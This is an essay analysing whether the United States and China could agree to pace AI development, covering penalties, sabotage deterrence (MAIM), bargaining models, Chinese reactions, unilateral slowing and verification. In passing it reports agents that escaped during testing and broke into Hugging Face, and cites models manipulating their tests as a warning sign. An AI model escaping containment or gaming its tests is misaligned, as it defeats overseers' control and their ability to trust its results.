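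A state considering a violation is deterred by the response it expects. The Soviet government could be almost certain that the United States would see the Krasnoyarsk radar, but it guessed that the reaction would be mild. The United States was more persistent than the Soviet government expected. This helped to get the radar removed, but it did not prevent its construction because the Soviet government had not foreseen it.

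### Penalties proposed for AI

Most proposals for AI agreements describe inspections in much more detail than penalties. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, is an exception. A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser isn't satisfied with the explanation, it can request a surprise inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect.

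This is fast by diplomatic standards, but the inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other could still use its intelligence agencies to investigate, and a refusal would look suspicious.

If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations to seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. A single state may take these actions if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Normally it must first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The state must publicly explain what it is targeting and stop once the danger is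 over. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression.

| Response | What the violator loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and extra inspections | Secrecy | The violator can stall or refuse |
| Surrender of chips | Capacity for further training | The violator has to hand them over |
| Loss of chip supplies or markets | Trade and future growth | Slow, and costly for those who impose it |
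| Sabotage or military attack | The project itself | Retaliation and war |

Cutting off a violator's chip supply seems the most natural penalty, and the certification scheme for civilian AI relies on it. It works best against countries that depend on imported chips and still receive them. China already faces American export controls, so threatening to impose them would not deter it. If an agreement first relaxed the controls, the United States could threaten to restore them, but China would also have time to stockpile chips.

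Military force has a mixed record. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. Koch and colleagues found the 1998 bombing counterproductive, but they also concluded that the threat of force was often the most effective inducement. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China do, and it is hard to imagine either accepting a missile strike on a data centre because it had signed a clause about measured actions. The clause is more credible against smaller states, but they do not develop the most advanced models.

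### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start with the threat of force and leave a treaty for later. They think an agreed halt without verification would be ineffective, because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. In their view, any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced a superintelligence that could dominate that power or escape control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

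"Superintelligence Strategy" describes escalating responses to a rival's bid for AI dominance, from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Because large data centres are hard to protect, the paper argues that the threat of such attacks already deters states, and that this deterrence needs no lengthy negotiation.

MAIM has two advantages in terms of the formula. A government that fears for its survival has its own reason to respond, which raises r without a council vote. A successful attack also takes away the gain before the violator can benefit from it.

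A government that relies on sabotage still has to detect AI projects and know which ones are dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they do not have to rely on spying alone and do not attack data centres that only run consumer services. A more stable version of the standoff they describe would therefore include many of the checks that a treaty would.

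Jason Ross Arnold makes this his main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they can be poor guides to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that owed much to better algorithms. Arnold also points out that a breakthrough could happen too fast for spies to report, that they would have to watch many laboratories, and that an agency spying to measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods. Either missing a real breakthrough or attacking a harmless project could be disastrous.

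Fear of a rival's bid for dominance makes a government more likely to attack a harmless project. Suppose the government expects 100 units of harm if it ignores a real bid, and 20 from the escalation that an attack would cause. If an attack would reliably stop the project, attacking has the lower expected harm once the government thinks the chance that the bid is real exceeds 20%. At that threshold, four in five attacks would hit projects that threatened no one.

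Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that covert sabotage in particular carries another danger. If a rival has secretly compromised a government's systems, that government may enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it has become, and both sides may expect to win.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that their proposals reduce the danger. This fairly defends talking about sabotage openly, since governments might attempt it anyway. But it does not answer the point about verification, because they concede that the standoff works better when rivals can see each other's projects.

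Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find most of the supporting conditions missing. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so there is no obvious moment to attack. Engineers can rebuild a damaged data centre or move the training elsewhere. The threat of sabotage may not be believable either. In 2018 the United States indicated that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

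Supporters of MAIM would draw the line at AI research carried out by AI systems with no human involvement. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line, since nobody has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a military response. But AI systems have been taking over research gradually, so a rival would have to tell a mostly automated laboratory from a fully automated one, and the two may look the same from outside.

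David Abecassis of MIRI objects that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. If that estimate is wrong, a standoff that depends on it could fail suddenly.

Nuclear deterrence also works through retaliation, which MAIM lacks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows the difference with a short calculation. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a chance π of destroying the enemy's arsenal, an up-front cost I, and a cost D if the enemy survives to strike back. The strike breaks even when the prize is worth

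V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a state with a 90% chance of success would need a prize worth about 122, and a state with a 10% chance would need one worth 9,100. Retaliation makes attacking unattractive even for a very large prize. In the paper's model of an AI race, the winner dominates the loser so completely that it need not fear retaliation. This is a strong assumption, since Wildeford and Delaney think a losing power might keep usable nuclear weapons or steal the winning model. But if it holds, threats of retaliation can deter the winner only before it finishes.

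Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by pre-emption. They quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. This is Iklé's problem again, because the violator risks only what it would have lost by complying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the violator down, since it would have to spend heavily on protection, and that the violator's refusal to negotiate would show others what it intended.

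Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, who wrote the RAND analysis with Rehman, have also written about ways to rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, specifically that of the AI industry. Making the industry resilient is in tension with MAIM, which needs each side's data centres to stay vulnerable.

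### A model that cannot be taken back

Soviet engineers could take the Krasnoyarsk radar apart while others watched, but a finished AI model is a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The violator could delete the model in front of inspectors, but they would have no way of knowing whether another copy existed.

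Taking away the violator's chips would still help, because a model cannot run without them and fewer chips mean fewer running copies. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on stopping AI development before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because after that inspectors would also have to control how the model is used, which is more intrusive.

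Penalties would also have to be much heavier after training. In the earlier example, with 90% detection and r at 0.5, a response that took away the gain of 9 had to leave the violator more than 11 worse off than if it had complied. If the violator keeps the model and its full gain, the penalty must also offset that gain, so it has to exceed 20.

The injured country might instead steal the model or train its own. This may be the most likely response, because it would restore the balance of power. But two countries would then have the kind of model the agreement was meant to prevent, which would not remedy the violation if the main fear was losing control of such a model.

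Detection must therefore come early enough for governments to decide and act. In the earlier example, inspectors with a 10% chance of discovery each month had a 47% chance of finding a six-month training run before it ended. If governments need two months to agree on the evidence and stop the run, the chance of finding it in time falls to 34%. To raise that to 90%, inspectors would need a 44% chance of discovery each month, compared with 32% if governments could act immediately.

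If a state openly violates the agreement, its breakout time is how long it needs to finish a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this time may be short under their draft agreement, because the chips would still exist. Dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them could lengthen it to a decade or more, but people would also lose the AI services they use now.

Governments could save time by choosing their responses in advance, as Koch and colleagues recommend for arms control generally, though they note that leaders may not want to be seen preparing for a partner to cheat. The first response would also need to be easy to reverse, since early evidence will often be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention joint off-switches, which might serve this purpose. Two countries that had installed one at a data centre could shut the centre down while inspectors investigated,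 and the owner would lose some computing time if the alarm was false. The switch would be no use at a hidden site, where a government would still have to choose between slow sanctions and a dangerous attack.

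## Whether rivals would want an agreement at all

Inspections, protections for secrets and penalties can help two governments keep an agreement only if there is one that both want. The bargaining range is the set of terms that every party prefers to having no agreement. If it is empty, no terms will satisfy everyone, however well the parties could check each other.

In Fearon's account of war, even enemies usually have a range of agreements that both would prefer to fighting, because two states that expect the same result could agree to it in advance and avoid the losses of war. Rivals have less to gain from avoiding an AI race, since much of the spending buys systems that governments want anyway.

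Rivals may also care mainly about how far one is ahead of the other. If they cared about nothing else, any terms that improved one country's position would worsen the other's just as much, so they could never both gain. Both have reason to sign only if the agreement spares them some burden or danger.

### A leader, a follower and a cap on training

The numbers in this example are invented. Country A leads in AI and country B follows. The strategic and economic benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 in total, and an agreement would give x to A and 100 − x to B. Without one, they race and the winner takes everything. Let a and b be what each government expects from racing. A signs only if x is more than a, and B signs only if 100 − x is more than b, so a range exists only if

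a + b < 100.

Suppose two rival governments, A and B, are competing for a lasting monopoly worth 100. A's leaders think they have a 90% chance of winning it, so they value continued competition at 90. B's leaders think they have a 30% chance of overtaking A, so they value it at 30. These estimates cannot both be right, but each government acts on its own estimate. A proposed cap on training would freeze the present gap, which is worth 75 to A and 25 to B. A refuses because it would be giving up a likely monopoly, and B refuses because the cap would make its second place permanent. No other cap works either, because A wants more than 90, while B wants at least 30 and so will leave A no more than 70.

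In the example, both sides would keep the agreement perfectly. Verification could achieve no more than that, so better inspections cannot help.

A shared fear can make both rivals want an agreement. Suppose both governments believe that a race has a 20% chance of producing an AI that nobody controls, leaving both with nothing, and that the cap would remove this danger. Government A now expects a payoff of 72 from racing, and government B expects 24.

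| Who sees a 20% risk of losing control | Least A would accept | Most B would leave A | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90 | 70 | None |
| Only A | 72 | 70 | None |
| Only B | 90 | 76 | None |
| Both | 72 | 76 | 72 to 76 |

Both sides would now accept the cap at 75 for A, which they had both refused. Verification also matters again, because the range is narrow. If the risk of undetected cheating made the agreement worth 3 less to each side, the range would close, and better checks could reopen it.

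Admitting fear also weakens a government's bargaining position. If A alone saw a 25% risk, it would accept as little as 67.5, and a deal would be possible between 67.5 and 70. Any such deal would be worse for A than freezing the gap. Each government therefore has a reason to sound calmer than it is, so public statements are a poor guide to how frightened either one is.

### Two governments that both hope to win

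American leaders mostly talk as if A's estimate were right. Trump wrote in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, House Speaker Mike Johnson warns that hasty regulation would make the United States lose the race, and Senator Ted Cruz says that if there have to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Even Anthropic, which wants a coordinated slowdown, insists on staying ahead, and its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, told a forum that nobody can "do safety from second place".

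Chris McGuire doubts how much the relationship can bear because both sides hope to win. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he points out that the United States has the advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the example, this combination pushes a + b above 100. A much larger lead might make B give up hope, and a much smaller one might make A less sure of winning.

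Rush Doshi, who spoke on the same panel in September, thinks Xi wants a stable relationship for the rest of Trump's term and hopes to use the time better than the Americans do (Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* (2026)). A government that expects its position to improve has little reason to accept a freeze now. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that an outcome with few if any guardrails probably suited both presidents "just fine".

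In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual one. Throttling here probably means holding back China's AI industry, for instance by restricting its access to chips.

In the example, such a threat works by making the race less attractive to B. If throttling cut B's chance of winning from 30% to 8%, both sides could accept a deal giving A between 90 and 92, even without any fear of losing control. B would get at most 10, leaving it still well behind A. If the fight over throttling also reduced A's expected payoff by 20, A's minimum would fall to 70, and the two could agree on 75 for A and 25 for B. A threat that hurts both sides leaves more room for a fair deal, but it is harder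 to believe. China has some reason to doubt the throttling threat, because Trump backed down from his 2025 trade war after effective Chinese retaliation, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*.

The United States has also begun to carry out the threat without asking for a deal. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the Chinese developer Moonshot might go from a major release every six months to less than one a year if it lost all access to these overseas chips. The United States could still offer to relax the rule, although Congress seems more likely to tighten it.

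Experts disagree about whether falling behind in AI would make China more interested in talks. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks China is becoming more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, particularly from a position of disadvantage. Both could be right if China wants to talk but not to sign anything that locks in its current position.

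### What Chinese officials and scholars object to

A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called Amodei's September essay on pacing "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". David Sacks concluded that China had "already rejected" a slowdown, the Associated Press reported.

*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that conclusion. In June and July, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than a thousand AI employees had said that safety might require slowing down. Chinese media reported some of this, but officials did not attack it. In his essay, Amodei also called for tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The official replies were overwhelmingly about how he and others described China, and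 only touched on pacing. The comparison is imperfect, since a chief executive's essay is a more prominent target than an employees' letter, but it suggests that Beijing objected mainly to the plan to hold China back.

Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection among Chinese technologists and policy specialists. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. A few influential people privately expressed interest in pacing. This is weak evidence about what the government would sign, though such interest may appear first in private.

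Other accounts put more weight on China's fear of being contained. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who say that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to stop both want to contain China. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium, says in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

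This suspicion is older than the pacing debate. At the first official AI talks, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser at the time, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, recounts reminding a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers had needed more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

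There are signs that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, which could make an agreement acceptable to both sides. In July 2026 Xi called for constantly refined measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes this statement in its collection. MIRI wants a halt and chose the statements to show that China would cooperate. But in September China's spy chief warned publicly that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party rule, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times that this matched private thinking in Xi's government. Neither Xi nor the spy chief is known to have proposed a limit on training. The measures Xi listed were laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all of which China could adopt while still trying to catch up.

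Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the main obstacles to cooperation against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI "less technical than political". Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, asks governments to avoid new sanctions just before talks and to stop treating every AI development as part of the rivalry. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not setting out a clear agenda of its own. Neither country has to give up much to cooperate against such misuse, so Xiao's judgment does not show that a cap on training would be easy to verify.

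Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown "might not be the right frame" for engaging China. Ng would start with steps such as sharing good practice in cybersecurity. These suggestions are realistic, but they do not address whether China would accept limits.

### Self-interest without trust

The Center for American Progress thinks shared danger is enough to start serious talks, even without mutual trust. An AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that alone gives Beijing a motive to negotiate. The think tank adds that Chinese leaders probably see the greatest danger in an American lab rushing out a new model, and believe they have their own companies under control.

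If so, their fear gives them a reason to want American restraint, and only indirectly a reason to offer their own. This fits a post by the state broadcaster CCTV that was widely read as China's conditions for the September talks. CCTV asked both countries to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and asked the United States to first show that any rules would bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress considers the second condition mostly met, because Washington had restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while exempting openly downloadable Chinese models. The Center proposes that the two countries start by agreeing on a narrow definition of a genuine threat.

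In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or halt in certain kinds of AI development. The signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or increasing attempts by models to manipulate their tests. Wagman prefers this to negotiating a permanent limit on the pace of development. She accepts that verification will be imperfect, but wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is in each country's interest.

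A conditional brake has an advantage over a cap because two governments that both expect to win can sign it. In the example with a 20% risk, suppose clear warning signs always come before a loss of control, and the brake then divides the benefits 75 to 25 between A and B. In the other 80% of cases, the race continues. A can expect 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 75 = 87, compared with 72 from an unrestricted race and 75 from the permanent cap. B can expect 29, compared with 24 from the race and 25 from the cap.

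The warnings have to be fairly good, though. Once one appears, A can brake and get 75, or continue and get 90 if the warning is false and nothing if it is right. Both governments would brake only if they thought the warning had at least a one-in-six chance of being right. A leader close to a breakthrough would be tempted to call it a false alarm. Wagman's brake could make an agreement more attractive but harder to verify, because the signs would appear inside companies, in research records and test results, and a rival would need far more access to see them than to count chips.

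### Slowing down alone

Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds an AI that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. Sheehan and Zhuang's findings cast some doubt on the claim that China won't slow down. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, disputes the claim that America can't slow down alone.

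It argues that Chinese developers progress quickly partly because they follow American ones. Distillation is the best-known way, but they can also buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months after American companies have used it, or adopt methods that those companies have already shown to work. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from them.

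The research group Epoch estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for models that American companies keep internal. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. IFP estimates that this should give them a lead of roughly 13 months, but that Chinese laboratories recover about six and a half of those months through distillation. There is little evidence for the distillation estimate.

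These estimates allow a rough calculation of how much restraint would shorten the American lead. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so if each doubling contributes equally to a 13-month lead, each adds just over three months. American companies would lose about three months of their lead by giving up half their compute, and six and a half months, nearly all of the measured gap, by giving up three-quarters. Better enforcement of chip controls would widen the American lead. According to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Losing both would set China back almost three months by the same calculation.

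ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. Limits on compute or on automated research would reduce the lead over Chinese developers but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer before release would probably preserve the lead, because Chinese developers would wait longer for something to copy. But delaying release does not address dangers inside a laboratory, such as the agents that escaped during testing and broke into Hugging Face.

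A limit on automated research is riskier for the United States than one would judge from the compute figures. If Chinese laboratories automated their research and doubled their pace while American laboratories kept theirs the same, a seven-month gap would close in seven months. China's chip shortage makes such a speedup less likely, because automated researchers also need compute.

The case for some unilateral slowing is fairly strong. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in 2025 that safety rules would cost too little to matter, although it estimated the American lead at one to two years, well above Epoch's measure of seven months. If the case holds, the United States could spend a few months on safety without inspecting anything in China. But a country that delays for longer than its lead must either accept being overtaken or know that its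 rival is waiting too, which requires an agreement and some way to check compliance.

Some people in Washington think the US lead over China leaves no time to spare. In 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks puts the lead at six to nine months and concludes that "every month counts". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how big a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Americans worry about Chinese engineers and electricity even where these matter little. For example, 87 of 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. If every lead feels too small, "get ahead first" will always be a reason not to slow down. Trying to get ahead can also encourage the automated research that the slowdown was supposed to restrain.

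### Companies, Congress and ratification

A president who wants an agreement also has to persuade people at home. In the example with shared fear, both leaders would accept any deal between 72 and 76. But if the senators whose votes A needs put its chance of winning at 95% instead of 90%, they will want more than 76, and no deal that B accepts will satisfy them.

American AI companies helped create this problem. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how these companies have used the fear of China to lobby against regulation, and argues that the story of a race has undermined international cooperation. American officials and defence firms had already become alarmed in 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Some of the companies now want to slow down, but politicians have heard for years that any delay helps China.

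Chinese companies also have reasons to resist an agreement. Mint reports that startups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to attract investment. A long pause might bankrupt them, while giants such as Alibaba and Tencent could rely on their other businesses. Beijing could subsidise the startups, but it would then be paying to keep its most inventive AI companies idle.

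Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. In September, a group of Democratic lawmakers asked Johnson to delay a recess so that Congress could pass AI safeguards. But Democrats and Republican critics of China are also pressing for tighter chip controls, and GZERO Media expects more of these in the annual defence bill. The new Congress may therefore be more willing to limit American companies, but also more likely to pass measures that China considers containment.

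A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US senators voting, so 34 opponents can block one if all 100 vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, three years after Clinton signed it. China's legislature is very unlikely to reject a treaty that Xi supports, so this obstacle is mostly on the American side.

A president can make a political commitment without the Senate's consent, as Barack Obama did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Donald Trump left that deal in 2018 without needing anyone's consent, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. If Chinese leaders were asked to open their data centres, they would have to consider whether the next American president might do the same. Congress could make an agreement somewhat harder to abandon by approving it as ordinary legislation, as it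 did in 1972 with the first limits on American and Soviet strategic missiles. Such legislation needs a simple majority in each house, though a filibuster can raise the Senate's requirement to 60 votes.

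## How authors rank the obstacles

A US–China agreement could fail because neither side can check it, because the checks would expose too many secrets, because nobody would punish a violation, or because one government would rather race. Authors disagree about which of these is the main obstacle, but they often mean different things by "main obstacle". It can be:

- a necessary condition, without which no agreement would last
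- the current block, meaning whatever would stop a deal if negotiators met tomorrow
- the best use of effort, meaning the problem where more work or money would do most to make a deal likely

A condition can be necessary for an agreement without being the most likely obstacle to it. Suppose a hypothetical deal needs two willing governments and a working verification system, and that over the next five years there is a 5% chance that both governments will be willing and a 50% chance that the system will work. If these chances are independent, the chance of a deal is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. A lack of will is more likely to block this deal than a lack of working verification is.

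Suppose a donor has $100 million to spend. Spending it on research would raise the chance of a working verification system to 90%, and so the chance of a deal to 4.5%. Spending it on persuading politicians would raise the chance of willing governments to 6%, and so the chance of a deal to only 3%. Research is then the better use of the money, even though political will is scarcer. If persuasion could raise the chance of willing governments to 10%, the chance of a deal would be 5%, and persuasion would be the better use.

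An agreement can have many necessary conditions. Iklé thought it needs a credible response to violations, and Coe and Vaynman think it needs inspections that do not reveal too much. Someone who considers verification essential can accept both conditions. Authors disagree only when they differ on what is blocking an agreement now or where effort should go.

### Verification first

*AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls confidence in the other side's compliance "the major obstacle" to an agreement on pacing. It describes a prisoner's dilemma in which countries that cannot check on each other have reason to assume the worst and cheat.

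The article recommends that Australia fund research on verification. Australia has no leading AI companies to protect, and no advanced project that could benefit from a rival's secrets. As an American ally, it would not look neutral to Beijing, but it could still contribute to an international body. It also has 160 data centres where researchers could test verification equipment. They could test power monitoring, for example, because early results suggest that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computation.

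This argument shows that a pacing agreement requires verification, but not that a lack of verification is what currently prevents one, because it assumes that governments would slow down if they could trust each other.

The article's own precedent, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, suggests that politics can be a harder obstacle than verification. By August 1996, negotiators in Geneva had a text that included a monitoring network and rules for inspections. India blocked it, which any single country could do under the conference's rules. Australia got around this through skilful diplomacy rather than better seismometers, by taking the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. The monitoring network now works well, but the treaty has still not taken effect because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

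Engineers who build verification tools also rank verification as the first obstacle. Amodo, which has a commercial interest in that ranking, writes that verification technology could let the United States and China pace AI development without naively trusting each other. It also asks governments and companies to say which claims they most need to check, because some tools can check only one kind of claim. A device that shows chips are doing no training would be little help if the two countries agreed to limit automated research instead. Engineers therefore need some political decisions before they can finish their work.

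David Sacks considers verification the current obstacle and thinks it is impossible. He told Fox News that a deal with China would "hand the whole ball game to China", the Associated Press reported. In the same report, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says a formal agreement may be nearly impossible but that the leaders don't need one yet. She thinks they "just need to create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries". Such an acknowledgment would require no verification, but it would not impose any limits.

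### Political will first

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI are more optimistic about what governments could check today. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), they find that most of the ideal technology is not ready, but argue that physical access can often replace it. If they are right, two determined governments could start verifying an agreement well before engineers finish the best equipment.

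Scher and Thiergart's simplest example is locating AI chips. Governments would declare their data centres, inspectors would look for a random sample of the declared chips, and cameras would show whether anyone removed them. This needs no new technology. Alternatively, chips could report their own location, for instance by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. Inspectors would then need far less access, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to take at least two years to produce chips secure enough for this. A secure processor fitted beside existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to make and install.

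Access can also help to rule out large training runs. Chips that train a model together must keep sending each other updates to its weights, whereas chips used to answer questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could have a data centre's chips divided into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need to enter the building and keep monitoring it, but not to read anyone's code.

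Slow connections would make it impractical for groups of chips to train a large model together, as a rough calculation shows. A group that writes 100,000 word fragments a second, at four bytes each, has to send out 400 kilobytes a second. A full set of updates for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, is two terabytes. Sending it at that speed would take about 58 days, and training requires many thousands of updates. A group could still train a model on its own. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 90 days but would need about 25 years to reach 10²⁶. The method would therefore suit a high compute threshold better than the low one in MIRI's draft agreement. Training methods that need less communication would weaken it, and Scher and Thiergart count progress in distributed training among the main threats to verification.

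Temporary access could make other measurements more useful too. Inspectors can't tell much about what chips are computing from a power meter alone, but if the owner let them see the code for a while, they could learn which patterns of power use go with which kinds of work. Scher and Thiergart also think governments could introduce interviews and whistleblower protections within a year. By contrast, they estimate that building AI systems that reliably refuse to help break a treaty could take one to 100 years.

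Access helps less with testing what a model can do. Inspectors might be able to confirm that they tested the model the developer uses, but the tests are still unreliable.

Scher and Thiergart do not explain where the political will would come from. They assume resolve like that of the United States after 11 September 2001, but among all the major powers. They also say political will is not enough, because a government may still decide to cheat. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also grants that some verification methods may not prove feasible. Their work therefore supports the claim that willing governments could do a lot now, but it cannot show how hard it would be to build the political will.

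A bigger problem with ranking the obstacles is that a government's willingness to sign depends on what it has to accept. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a government. Letting foreign inspectors into its data centres would expose secrets worth 12 to it, while automatic devices would expose secrets worth only 4. The government refuses today but would sign once the devices existed. It would also sign without them if a frightening accident raised the agreement's value to 13. One observer could correctly say that the government lacks political will, and another that it lacks technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can make up for missing technology, but better technology can also make up for some of the missing will.

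The think tank IFP agrees with Scher and Thiergart about the facts but stresses that governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to use intrusive or aggressive measures, such as large-scale inspections or closing data centres. It therefore wants the US government to develop better verification tools now. Scher and Thiergart would probably not object, since they also want research to start early. MIRI wrote in its 2026 summary of their work that early research would make verification more robust and its tradeoffs less severe.

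The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will* that persuading officials is also the best use of effort. The essay is about AI safety in general, and its author admits to having an interest in the conclusion. By its count, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and it estimates that American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate. One of its examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which is still not mandatory, although experts have recommended it for years and the US government's AI plan mentions it.

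DNA screening is good evidence that governments can neglect a measure that needs no new technology. But a country can screen DNA orders whatever its rivals do, so the example is weak evidence about agreements where each side fears the other will cheat. The essay also cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods of persuasion known, changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The essay concludes that officials need to hear the same message many times from different people. This may be right, but persuasion could then be slow and expensive.

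Another essay, *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, argues that countries with a clear shared goal can work out the details as they negotiate. The nuclear powers all wanted to avoid nuclear war, and they agreed on a series of treaties over several decades. The essay contrasts this with the pandemic treaty that governments began discussing in 2021. They never agreed on its purpose and, in the essay's view, ended up with almost no real commitments.

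Disputes over details can also stop governments that share a goal from reaching an agreement. The essay acknowledges that in 1946 the Soviet Union and the United States both proposed to eliminate nuclear weapons but disagreed about how, which delayed any agreement on their spread for decades. In 1963, a dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections helped prevent a complete test ban.

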